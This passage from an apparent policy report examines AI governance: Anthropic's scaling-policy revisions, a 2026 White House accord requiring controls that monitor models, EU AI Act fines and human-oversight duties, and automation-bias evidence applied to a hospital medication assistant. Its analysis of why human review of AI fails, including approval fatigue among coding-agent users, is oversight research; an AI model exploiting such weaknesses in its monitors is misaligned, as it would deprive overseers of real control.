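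Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on all developers, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It also says the earlier versions had successes, as they pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

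In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a binding pledge.

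Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, trace the warning to a footnote. In the first version of the policy, the footnote covered only an extreme emergency. The second version broadened it, so that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also explain that the old design gave a company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to adopt costly safeguards or pause. They came to view the update fairly favourably, since they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a pledge the company would not follow. But they expect that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company still largely evaluates itself.

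Their argument for honesty is sound but limited, and it also means that the old pledge protected the public less than it seemed to. If Anthropic is right about the collective action problem, one company's voluntary pledge weakens as competition grows, which is a good argument for binding rules on all companies. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should press harder for such rules.

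The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, records four revisions in under five months. One added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance, demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. A later one guaranteed access to the completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Some of these changes tighten the policy and some loosen it, and Anthropic could make all of them without outside approval.

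### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

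The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
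- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories give trust as a reason, along with safety. They write that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta added that the controls should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The signatories also acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

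| Question | Anthropic's policy, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | On procedure, yes: a risk report every three to six months. On future safeguards, much less | It names four layers but does not define "robust" controls |
| Can outsiders check? | They can read redacted reports. An outside firm reviews procedure about once a year, but must review the risk assessment itself only in narrow cases | An auditor can, and reports to a committee of the company's own board |
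| Can the author change it alone? | Yes, with the approval of its board | The text is shared, but each company designs its own controls |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation and the trust of staff | Reputation, and perhaps a stricter law later |

The external auditor is a real improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The terms The Western Journal quotes also set no deadline and do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. Anyone repeating the work of Wang and colleagues on this accord in 2028 would face much the same problem.

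### Medicine and the charge of ethics washing

Many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues that such abstract principles work in medicine but may fail in AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

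Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers answer to employers, whose interests may differ from those of users. Medicine's long professional history gives a fairly detailed idea of what a good doctor is, while developers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable tradition. Hospitals have tested ways to turn principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and review boards. Doctors who behave badly can lose their licences or be sued for malpractice.

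In the hospital's case, the pharmacist who knowingly approves an overdose risks her career, but the engineer who removes the dose check to meet a deadline has no licence to lose. The ACM could expel a member for violating its code, but the member could go on programming. This may be one reason why McNamara and his colleagues found so little effect, because they tested the text of a code without the professional enforcement it would have in medicine.

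Some of the gap has narrowed since 2019. Dainow and Brey's 63 tasks are an attempt to supply the missing methods, though they lack the track record. In a hospital, R3 also requires a clinician to decide, and clinicians have the professional duties, training and liability that the developers lack. The comparison with medicine is therefore most worrying for requirements that only the developers can meet, such as testing the assistant for unequal treatment under R4. It also offers little support for doing without law, because courts and licensing boards back up medical ethics.

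Ethics washing is a more serious charge than ineffectiveness because it concerns motive. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, made the charge in a 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*. He wrote that the group had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens by their conduct. By his account, the phrase disappeared from the guidelines after other members objected, and industry used the debate about ethics to delay real regulation.

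Supporters of soft law reply that it is quick, adaptable and helps prepare the way for legislation. The expert group published its guidelines less than a year after it first met. The AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, took more than three years from proposal to adoption in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages after that. Marchant argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that soft law may be better than the other forms of governance, despite its serious flaws.

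R2 is a good example of preparation. The 2019 guidelines said that people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The AI Act made this a legal duty for suppliers of systems that interact with people, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI. Human oversight, another of the group's seven requirements, became a duty for high-risk systems. The Act even bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, though it does not cover military systems. Laws have also drawn on company policies. Williams and Freund write that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and rules under the AI Act, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own framework.

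This record shows that soft law doesn't always replace legislation. It doesn't show that legislation would have come later without the guidelines, or that companies gained nothing from the five years between the guidelines and the legislation. The other two advantages also have a drawback. Anthropic could improve its policy four times in under five months because nobody else had to agree, and it could drop its pause pledge for the same reason. A company that can quickly adapt its rules to new technology can also quickly weaken them when its financial results are poor.

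### Law also depends on compliance

Hard law changes who can alter a rule and the penalty for breaking it. Breaches of most duties in the AI Act, including the duty behind R2, carry a fine under Article 99 of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices such as social scoring, the maximum is 35 million euros or 7 per cent. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies.

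Whether this deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that the supplier of the medication assistant has a yearly turnover of 500 million euros, so that both limits come to 15 million. Full compliance would cost it 4 million euros a year. Suppose also that regulators catch 20 per cent of offenders in any year and always impose the maximum fine. Then:

- expected fine per year: 0.20 × 15 million = 3 million euros;
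- saving from non-compliance per year: 4 million euros;
- chance of detection at which the two are equal: 4 ÷ 15, or about 27 per cent.

A supplier that cared only about money would break the law, because doing so would save it an average of a million euros a year. The regulator could remove this incentive by catching more than 27 per cent of offenders. For a larger company, with a turnover of 5 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 150 million, so if compliance still cost 4 million, a detection rate of just under 3 per cent would be enough.

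The model is too simple because it considers only the fine and ignores other costs of a breach, such as lawsuits by patients, an order to withdraw the product, and hospitals switching to other suppliers. If these losses came to 5 million euros, the expected cost at 20 per cent detection would be 0.20 × 20 million, or 4 million, and the supplier would gain nothing by breaking the law. Reputation, the main force behind soft law, can therefore make up for a weak regulator.

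The model's other omissions make the law look stronger than it is. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine on a first offender, and if the usual fine were half the maximum, the break-even chance of detection would be 53 per cent. A company may also comply only in part, or wrongly believe that it complies. The model assumes that managers know the chance of detection and base their decisions on it, but some people never read the law and many obey it simply because it is the law.

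The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the AI Act is too new to provide a reliable one. National authorities enforce most of the Act, so the real chance of detection will depend on how many inspectors each country hires and what they know about AI. The Act's duties take effect in stages, with those for high-risk systems last, so a hospital should check whether a duty already applies to its supplier before it relies on the threat of a fine.

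Volkswagen broke emissions limits even though they were legally binding and regulators tested cars against them. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at the company raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. The scandal had cost Volkswagen 30 billion dollars by 2017, and by one estimate the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. The legal penalties were severe, but preventing the harm had depended on someone inside the company obeying the law or reporting the violation, and for years nobody did.

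The same holds for R1. Even if a statute sets maximum doses, the assistant can still send the order until an engineer builds the pharmacy gate, and a fine comes only after the patient has received the overdose.

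## Putting a person in charge of checking the system

Human oversight is appealing because it can prevent harm, while a fine punishes it afterward. For example, a clinician who reads a medication order before it reaches the pharmacy can prevent an overdose. Lawmakers in many countries have made human oversight a condition for using AI in serious decisions. How much harm it prevents depends on when the person acts, what she can see and how many orders she has to read.

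### Approval, monitoring and periodic review

With approval before each action, the system proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. With monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. These two arrangements are commonly called "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 134 studies, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) write that uses with a high potential for harm usually need a person in the loop, or one with power over the system's goals and limits, while monitoring may be enough where less is at stake. With periodic review, a person examines a batch of past outputs, perhaps once a month, and changes or withdraws the system if the results are bad.

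R3 calls for approval, because a clinician cannot make the final treatment decision after the pharmacy has dispensed the drug. Monitoring would suit R2, since a nurse could follow several patient chats at once and step in when someone seems to think the assistant is her colleague. R4 needs periodic review, because unequal treatment only shows up across many patients.

Each arrangement has a drawback. When a person must approve every order, their work grows with the number of orders. A monitor has to notice a problem in time to act, which is easier with a slow conversation than with an order that goes through in two seconds. Periodic review comes too late for the patients in the batch, who have already been treated.

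### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. Providers, meaning the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer, which in this case is the hospital. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

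- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

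Article 14 is mostly about the oversight that the provider makes possible. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require a person to approve every output. A hospital could therefore comply by monitoring the assistant, and R3 is stricter than the Act.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both dates. Its preamble gives the reasons: the technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III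 and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The general transparency rules, which include the duty behind R2, have applied since 2 August 2026.

The medication assistant would probably count as medical device software, which falls under Annex I, so the hospital should plan for the 2028 date. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the Commission may limit several requirements, including Article 14, for certain AI safety components where the product's own law protects people at least as well as the Act does. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which systems this covers, and the hospital should watch for that decision.

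### Four conditions, applied to R3

What Article 14 requires depends mostly on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, based on the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. That means she can change the outcome, knows enough to see what needs changing, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to do the job properly. The table applies these conditions to the clinician in R3, using invented failures.

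| Condition | What the clinician needs | How the hospital could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The order waits for her, and her correction reaches the pharmacy | The software releases any draft that she has not opened within ten minutes |
| Epistemic access | The patient's record, the data the assistant used, and knowledge of the drug | The screen shows the drug, the dose and a green tick |
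| Self-control | Enough rest and time to keep her mind on the patient | She gets 200 drafts at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants the right treatment for this patient | The ward rewards fast approval, and every override requires a written report |

The overseer needs all four. A clinician with a working override button, plenty of time and good intentions will still approve a wrong dose if the assistant calculated it from last year's body weight and the screen doesn't show the weight. Sterz and colleagues point out a related gap in the law, because Article 14 refers to interpreting a system's output but never mentions its input.

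Accountability can help or hurt oversight. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let an output stand even though they believe it is wrong. Conflicting roles can also distort intentions, as with a manager who has to check a hiring tool for unfairness and also fill posts with the candidates it ranks highest. The law can do little about intentions directly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of how to organise work, suggests that interface designers can influence them, because a motivating and satisfying job makes the right intentions more likely.

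Medicine also shows why a hospital would want R3. Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025), in *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, argue against building medical AI that always follows clinical guidelines, because guidelines don't settle every case. A patient with several illnesses may need a drug for one of them that makes another worse. Somebody has to weigh the benefit against the harm, and a clinician who lacks epistemic access or time can't do that, even if she signs the order.

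The four conditions are a good checklist for finding out why an oversight arrangement will fail. But they come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. Their paper is conceptual, so experiments are needed to find out how well real overseers do.

### What happens when people check machines

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and official guidance, that call for people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that "the vast majority" of that research suggests people cannot do what the policies expect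 of them.

He objects that an agency can escape the ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Giving people discretion to override the system is a more serious safeguard, but he cites evidence that they use it badly. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release people from software that estimates a defendant's risk, and some studies found that they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. To make oversight meaningful, policymakers usually want systems to provide explanations, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

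Psychologists knew about the tendency to defer to machines, called automation bias, long before language models existed. It leads to errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested errors of commission on 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Expertise helped a lot but did not prevent the errors. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong, while very experienced ones fell from about 82 to about 46 per cent.

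In a newer experiment, reported in the 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They randomly divided the doctors into two groups. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, and the other could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group with the faulty advice scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85 per cent for the other group. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but it gives reason not to treat a training course as proof that staff will notice errors. The Act's phrase about remaining "aware" of automation bias also looks weak, because people can know about the bias and still have it.

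Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, though the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, which means they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. For R4, this means the hospital would gain more from fixing the assistant than from asking clinicians to correct for it.

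*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the widest summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

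This supports Green, but two details limit what the hospital can conclude from it. First, the combination did better than people alone, so a clinician may well do better with the assistant than without it. Second, the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a reviewer who makes a few harmless recommendations worse but stops one lethal dose is worth having even though the average falls.

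There is also evidence that people catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. That seems a fairer description than Green's of whether people ever notice errors, though not of whether they can be relied on to do so.

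The newest figures come from programmers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests. We can't tell from this figure alone whether users approve requests without reading them, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93 per cent if that share were harmless.

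Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more informative because it follows what people do as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving the agent's actions in advance to monitoring its work. That may be sensible for a programmer who can undo a bad change, but a hospital that asked for approval and got monitoring instead would no longer meet R3. Both sets of figures come from the company that sells the product.

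### Ten thousand recommendations a month

Suppose the medication assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and clinicians spend 30 seconds on each. The hospital doesn't know how good they are at spotting errors, so it works out two cases:

| | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 200 |
| Caught | 120 | 60 |
| Missed | 80 | 140 |
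| Reviewing time | about 83 hours | about 83 hours |
| Time per error caught | about 42 minutes | about 83 minutes |

Reviewing takes up half a full-time job in both columns, and in both the log lists 10,000 recommendations that a clinician has looked at. A hospital that records only approvals could not tell which column describes it.

The pessimistic column is plausible, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Judging a prescription is different from searching a picture, but a clinician who has just approved 49 correct drafts in a row has good reason to expect the fiftieth to be correct too. Sterz and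 colleagues similarly argue that it is rational to turn one's attention away from a reliable system, and that after a while without bad consequences this becomes a habit of carelessness. Making the assistant more accurate could therefore lead its reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent but the catch rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the number of errors getting through would fall only from 80 to 70.

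The table also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. Of the 10,000 recommendations, 9,800 are right. If clinicians wrongly change 1 per cent of those, they introduce 98 errors. At a catch rate of 60 per cent they correct 120 errors, more than they introduce, but at 30 per cent they correct only 60. These counts ignore severity, and swapping one suitable painkiller for another does less damage than letting a tenfold overdose through. Still, wrongly changing correct recommendations can lead to the losses in the meta-analysis even when every reviewer is trying to help.

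### Blame without control

When one of the missed errors injures a patient, an investigator will find a clinician's name on the order. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system, such as this clinician, to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for events over which she had little control.

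One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments contradicted each other. Public accounts focused on the mistakes the pilots made, but years of automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and the autopilot returned control to them when the plane was especially hard to fly.

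Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, calling their work "sloppy" and saying that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have been more thorough, but argues that the people who chose to buy the system and those who sold it had far more influence on the outcome than the detective did. He sees a similarly convenient defence in Austria, where the public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but called the algorithm a mere second opinion when people criticised it.

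The four conditions help to distinguish a fair accusation from a crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A clinician who had all three and approved a draft without reading it deserves blame. But if she had 30 seconds, a green tick and 199 other drafts to get through, she lacked at least one of them, and the responsibility lies largely with whoever designed her job. R3 increases the danger of confusing these two cases because it assigns her the final decision in advance. A hospital that adopts R3 should therefore record, along with her signature, how many drafts she had, how long she could spend on each, and what the screen displayed.

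### Repairs, and which of them have evidence

The easiest fix is to plant errors on purpose. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers who is missing what. The hospital could mix 200 wrong drafts into the monthly 10,000. That would add less than two hours of reviewing and roughly double the share of wrong drafts, to about 4 per cent. If clinicians caught 120 of the 200, the hospital could estimate their catch rate at 60 per cent, give or take seven points, and would know which column of the table applied to it. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones, or the estimate will be too high. The software must also withdraw each planted draft as soon as the clinician has decided, so that a fake overdose approved by mistake never reaches a patient.

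Researchers have tested parts of this. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at finding rare ones afterwards. Sterz and colleagues cite a study in which people who met system errors during training could become better at spotting them later. Neither finding comes from clinicians reviewing an AI's drug orders, and no published trial appears to have measured whether planting errors in such orders makes patients safer.

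Another repair is to have the clinician enter the treatment she thinks right before she sees the assistant's draft. Green and Sterz and colleagues both cite laboratory evidence that forcing people to think before they see or accept a recommendation reduces their reliance on bad advice, though it also makes them like the system less. This repair fits R3 better than any other because it ensures that the clinician makes a considered decision, which a signature cannot prove. But at two minutes a case, 10,000 cases a month would take 333 hours, the work of two full-time clinicians, which might remove the hospital's reason for buying the assistant.

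So the hospital would have to choose which cases deserve the effort. Suppose a screening tool flags 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations, and these contain 160 of the 200 errors. In the same 83 hours, clinicians could spend two and a half minutes on each flagged case instead of 30 seconds on every case. If the extra time raised their catch rate from 60 to 90 per cent, they would stop 144 errors and miss 56, compared with the 80 they miss when they review everything. If their catch rate stayed at 60 per cent, they would stop only 96 and miss 104, because nobody would review the 40 errors that the tool did not flag. The two arrangements break even at a catch rate of 75 per cent. Selection therefore helps only if the tool is good and the extra time makes clinicians noticeably better at catching errors. It also leaves a problem under R3, because a clinician still has to decide the other 8,000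 cases.

Of the repairs, selection has the strongest evidence. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The best test in medicine is the MASAI trial in Sweden, in which about 106,000 women had breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read nearly every scan, as is usual in Europe. For the rest, an AI scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed that 29 per cent more cancers were detected in the AI group, with 44 per cent less reading. Results published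 in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common in that group. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial supports giving some scans more human attention than others but provides little evidence about removing that attention altogether.

Green would regard all of these as improvements to human oversight, which he thinks institutions should not take for granted. He asks a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, which rules out uses that violate basic rights even when they are well supervised. Because Green presumes that oversight doesn't work without evidence that it does, the agency must then show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, first with lay volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the work. The public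 or an elected body reviews the report and can reject it, and the agency keeps monitoring after adoption.

This procedure is untested as a whole, though Green borrows parts of it from existing practice, such as a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The procedure would be slow, and it would still depend on human compliance, because officials might prefer a weak experiment to an unwelcome result. But its central demand is reasonable, and the MASAI trial comes close to meeting it for one use in one country, because it compared radiologists and the AI working together, on real patients, with the arrangement they would replace.

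The hospital could run a similar test on a small scale before launch. For a month, clinicians would treat patients as usual and, in separate sessions, review the assistant's drafts for past cases, which would contain 200 known errors. If they caught only 30 per cent of the errors, then under Green's rule their review would not justify using the assistant, even if a clinician signed every order.

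## Turning an ethical requirement into a rule a machine can check

To block an excessive dose, a gate needs more exact instructions than R1 gives. A pharmacist who reads "no dose above the permitted maximum" fills in the rest from her training, but engineers have to write the rest down. For each requirement, they must name:

1. the event that sets off the check;
2. the facts that the check needs;
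3. the response, meaning what the system may or must do;
4. the exceptions.

For R1, the event is the assistant submitting an order. The response is to pass the order on if the dose is within the maximum, and otherwise to hold it and tell the clinician.

Specifying the facts the gate needs is harder. A healthy adult should usually take no more than 1 gram of paracetamol at a time and 4 grams in 24 hours. If the gate checks only single doses, a patient could get 1 gram four times a day under the drug's own name and the same amount again in a cold remedy that contains it, for a total of 8 grams. The definition of "dose" therefore has to include the day's total across all products, so the gate needs the patient's other prescriptions as well as the new order. It also needs the patient's age and weight and, for some drugs, a measure of kidney function.

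A specialist may have good reason to exceed the usual limit for one patient, so the hospital must decide who can authorise an exception and how to signal that authorisation to the gate.

### Origins in machine ethics

The idea of checking a machine's actions against explicit ethical rules comes from machine ethics, a field that took shape in the 2000s. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, a component between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It would permit lethal force only if some obligation required it and neither the laws of war nor the rules of engagement prohibited it. The pharmacy gate similarly sits between the assistant's order and the drug.

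In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished top-down from bottom-up approaches. Designers working top-down start from a rule or an ethical theory and work out what the machine must do, while those working bottom-up let the machine learn acceptable behaviour from examples and experience. Wallach and Allen thought that a capable moral machine would probably need both. Writing R1 as a rule is top-down, while training a language model to refuse dangerous requests is mostly bottom-up. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes combining the two by using explicit, checkable rules both during a model's development and when it chooses an action.

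Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a governor that simulates each action and scores the outcome for everyone involved, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. They describe an earlier experiment in which a small robot had to reach a target while other robots, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The robot normally avoided collisions but could get in a human's way to prevent a fall. With one human, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

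Dennis and her co-authors rebuilt the governor in a simplified simulation and analysed it with a model checker, a program that checks every possible run. They proved that if the robot believed the first human was in danger and saw a safe path to him, it never came to believe that he had fallen into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell. The governor reasoned correctly, but the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human, so the robot could not always act on that reasoning.

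### Two logics for stating R1

That proof used temporal logic, which deals with what happens over time, while deontic logic deals with what ought to happen. The table states R1 using the main terms of each logic. In the formulas, → means "if, then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and □ means "at every moment".

| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | O(dose ≤ maximum) | The dose must be at or below the maximum |
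| Permission | P(dose = maximum) | The assistant may order exactly the maximum |
| Prohibition | F(dose > maximum) | The assistant must not order more than the maximum |
| Always | □(order → dose ≤ maximum) | Whenever the assistant issues an order, the dose is at or below the maximum |
| Never | □¬(order ∧ dose > maximum) | At no moment does the assistant issue an order above the maximum |
| Until | blocked U corrected | An excessive order stays blocked until someone corrects the dose |

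Forbidding something is the same as requiring its absence, so the obligation and the prohibition express one norm. "Always" and "never" are equivalent here for a similar reason. The standard "until" operator, however, also implies that someone will eventually correct the dose. An order that nobody corrects should stay blocked forever, so the engineers need the weaker version, usually written W, which doesn't imply that a correction will happen.

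An obligation remains in force after someone violates it, whereas a single excessive order makes the "always" formula false. The gate mainly needs the temporal version because it has to stop such orders. The hospital also needs norms for what to do after a violation, for example that a nurse who discovers an overdose must call a doctor at once.

Norms that say what must happen once another norm has been broken are hard to formalise. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives the example of a cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. An owner who gets a dog breaks the first rule and must then build the fence it forbids. Wiles's software does not yet handle this kind of reasoning.

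He also separates obligations and permissions from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. In his example, a person who signs a contract counts as an employee, and an employee may enter the office. R1 needs a constitutive norm too, because the hospital has to specify whether paracetamol in a cold remedy counts towards the dose.

Full precision makes rules hard to write. Wiles's formula for the rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room has eight variables, and he remarks that no lawyer will ever write such a thing. He therefore tested whether the language model GPT-4 could translate legal statements into his notation. Three of its four translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm, and two of these imposed obligations on the wrong people. Four translations by an old model can't show how often current models make such mistakes. But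 the faulty code ran without an error message, so only someone who compared it with the original statement would have noticed. A hospital that lets a language model write the rules for its gate should have a pharmacist make that comparison.

### Defaults and "unless" clauses

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are a compromise between everyday language and formal logic, meant for lawyers, ethicists and care staff as well as programmers. Each rule has a default, "when this happens, do that", and may include exceptions in "unless" clauses.

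*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team arrives at a rule a machine can check. The team starts from a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and chooses a proxy the system can detect, such as whether the user agrees to a call for help. The team then matches the proxy to something the system can do, in this case recognise speech, and writes the rule. The rule language separates events, such as a smoke alarm going off, from measures, which are facts the system can look up when needed. It also allows deadlines, such as "within two minutes".

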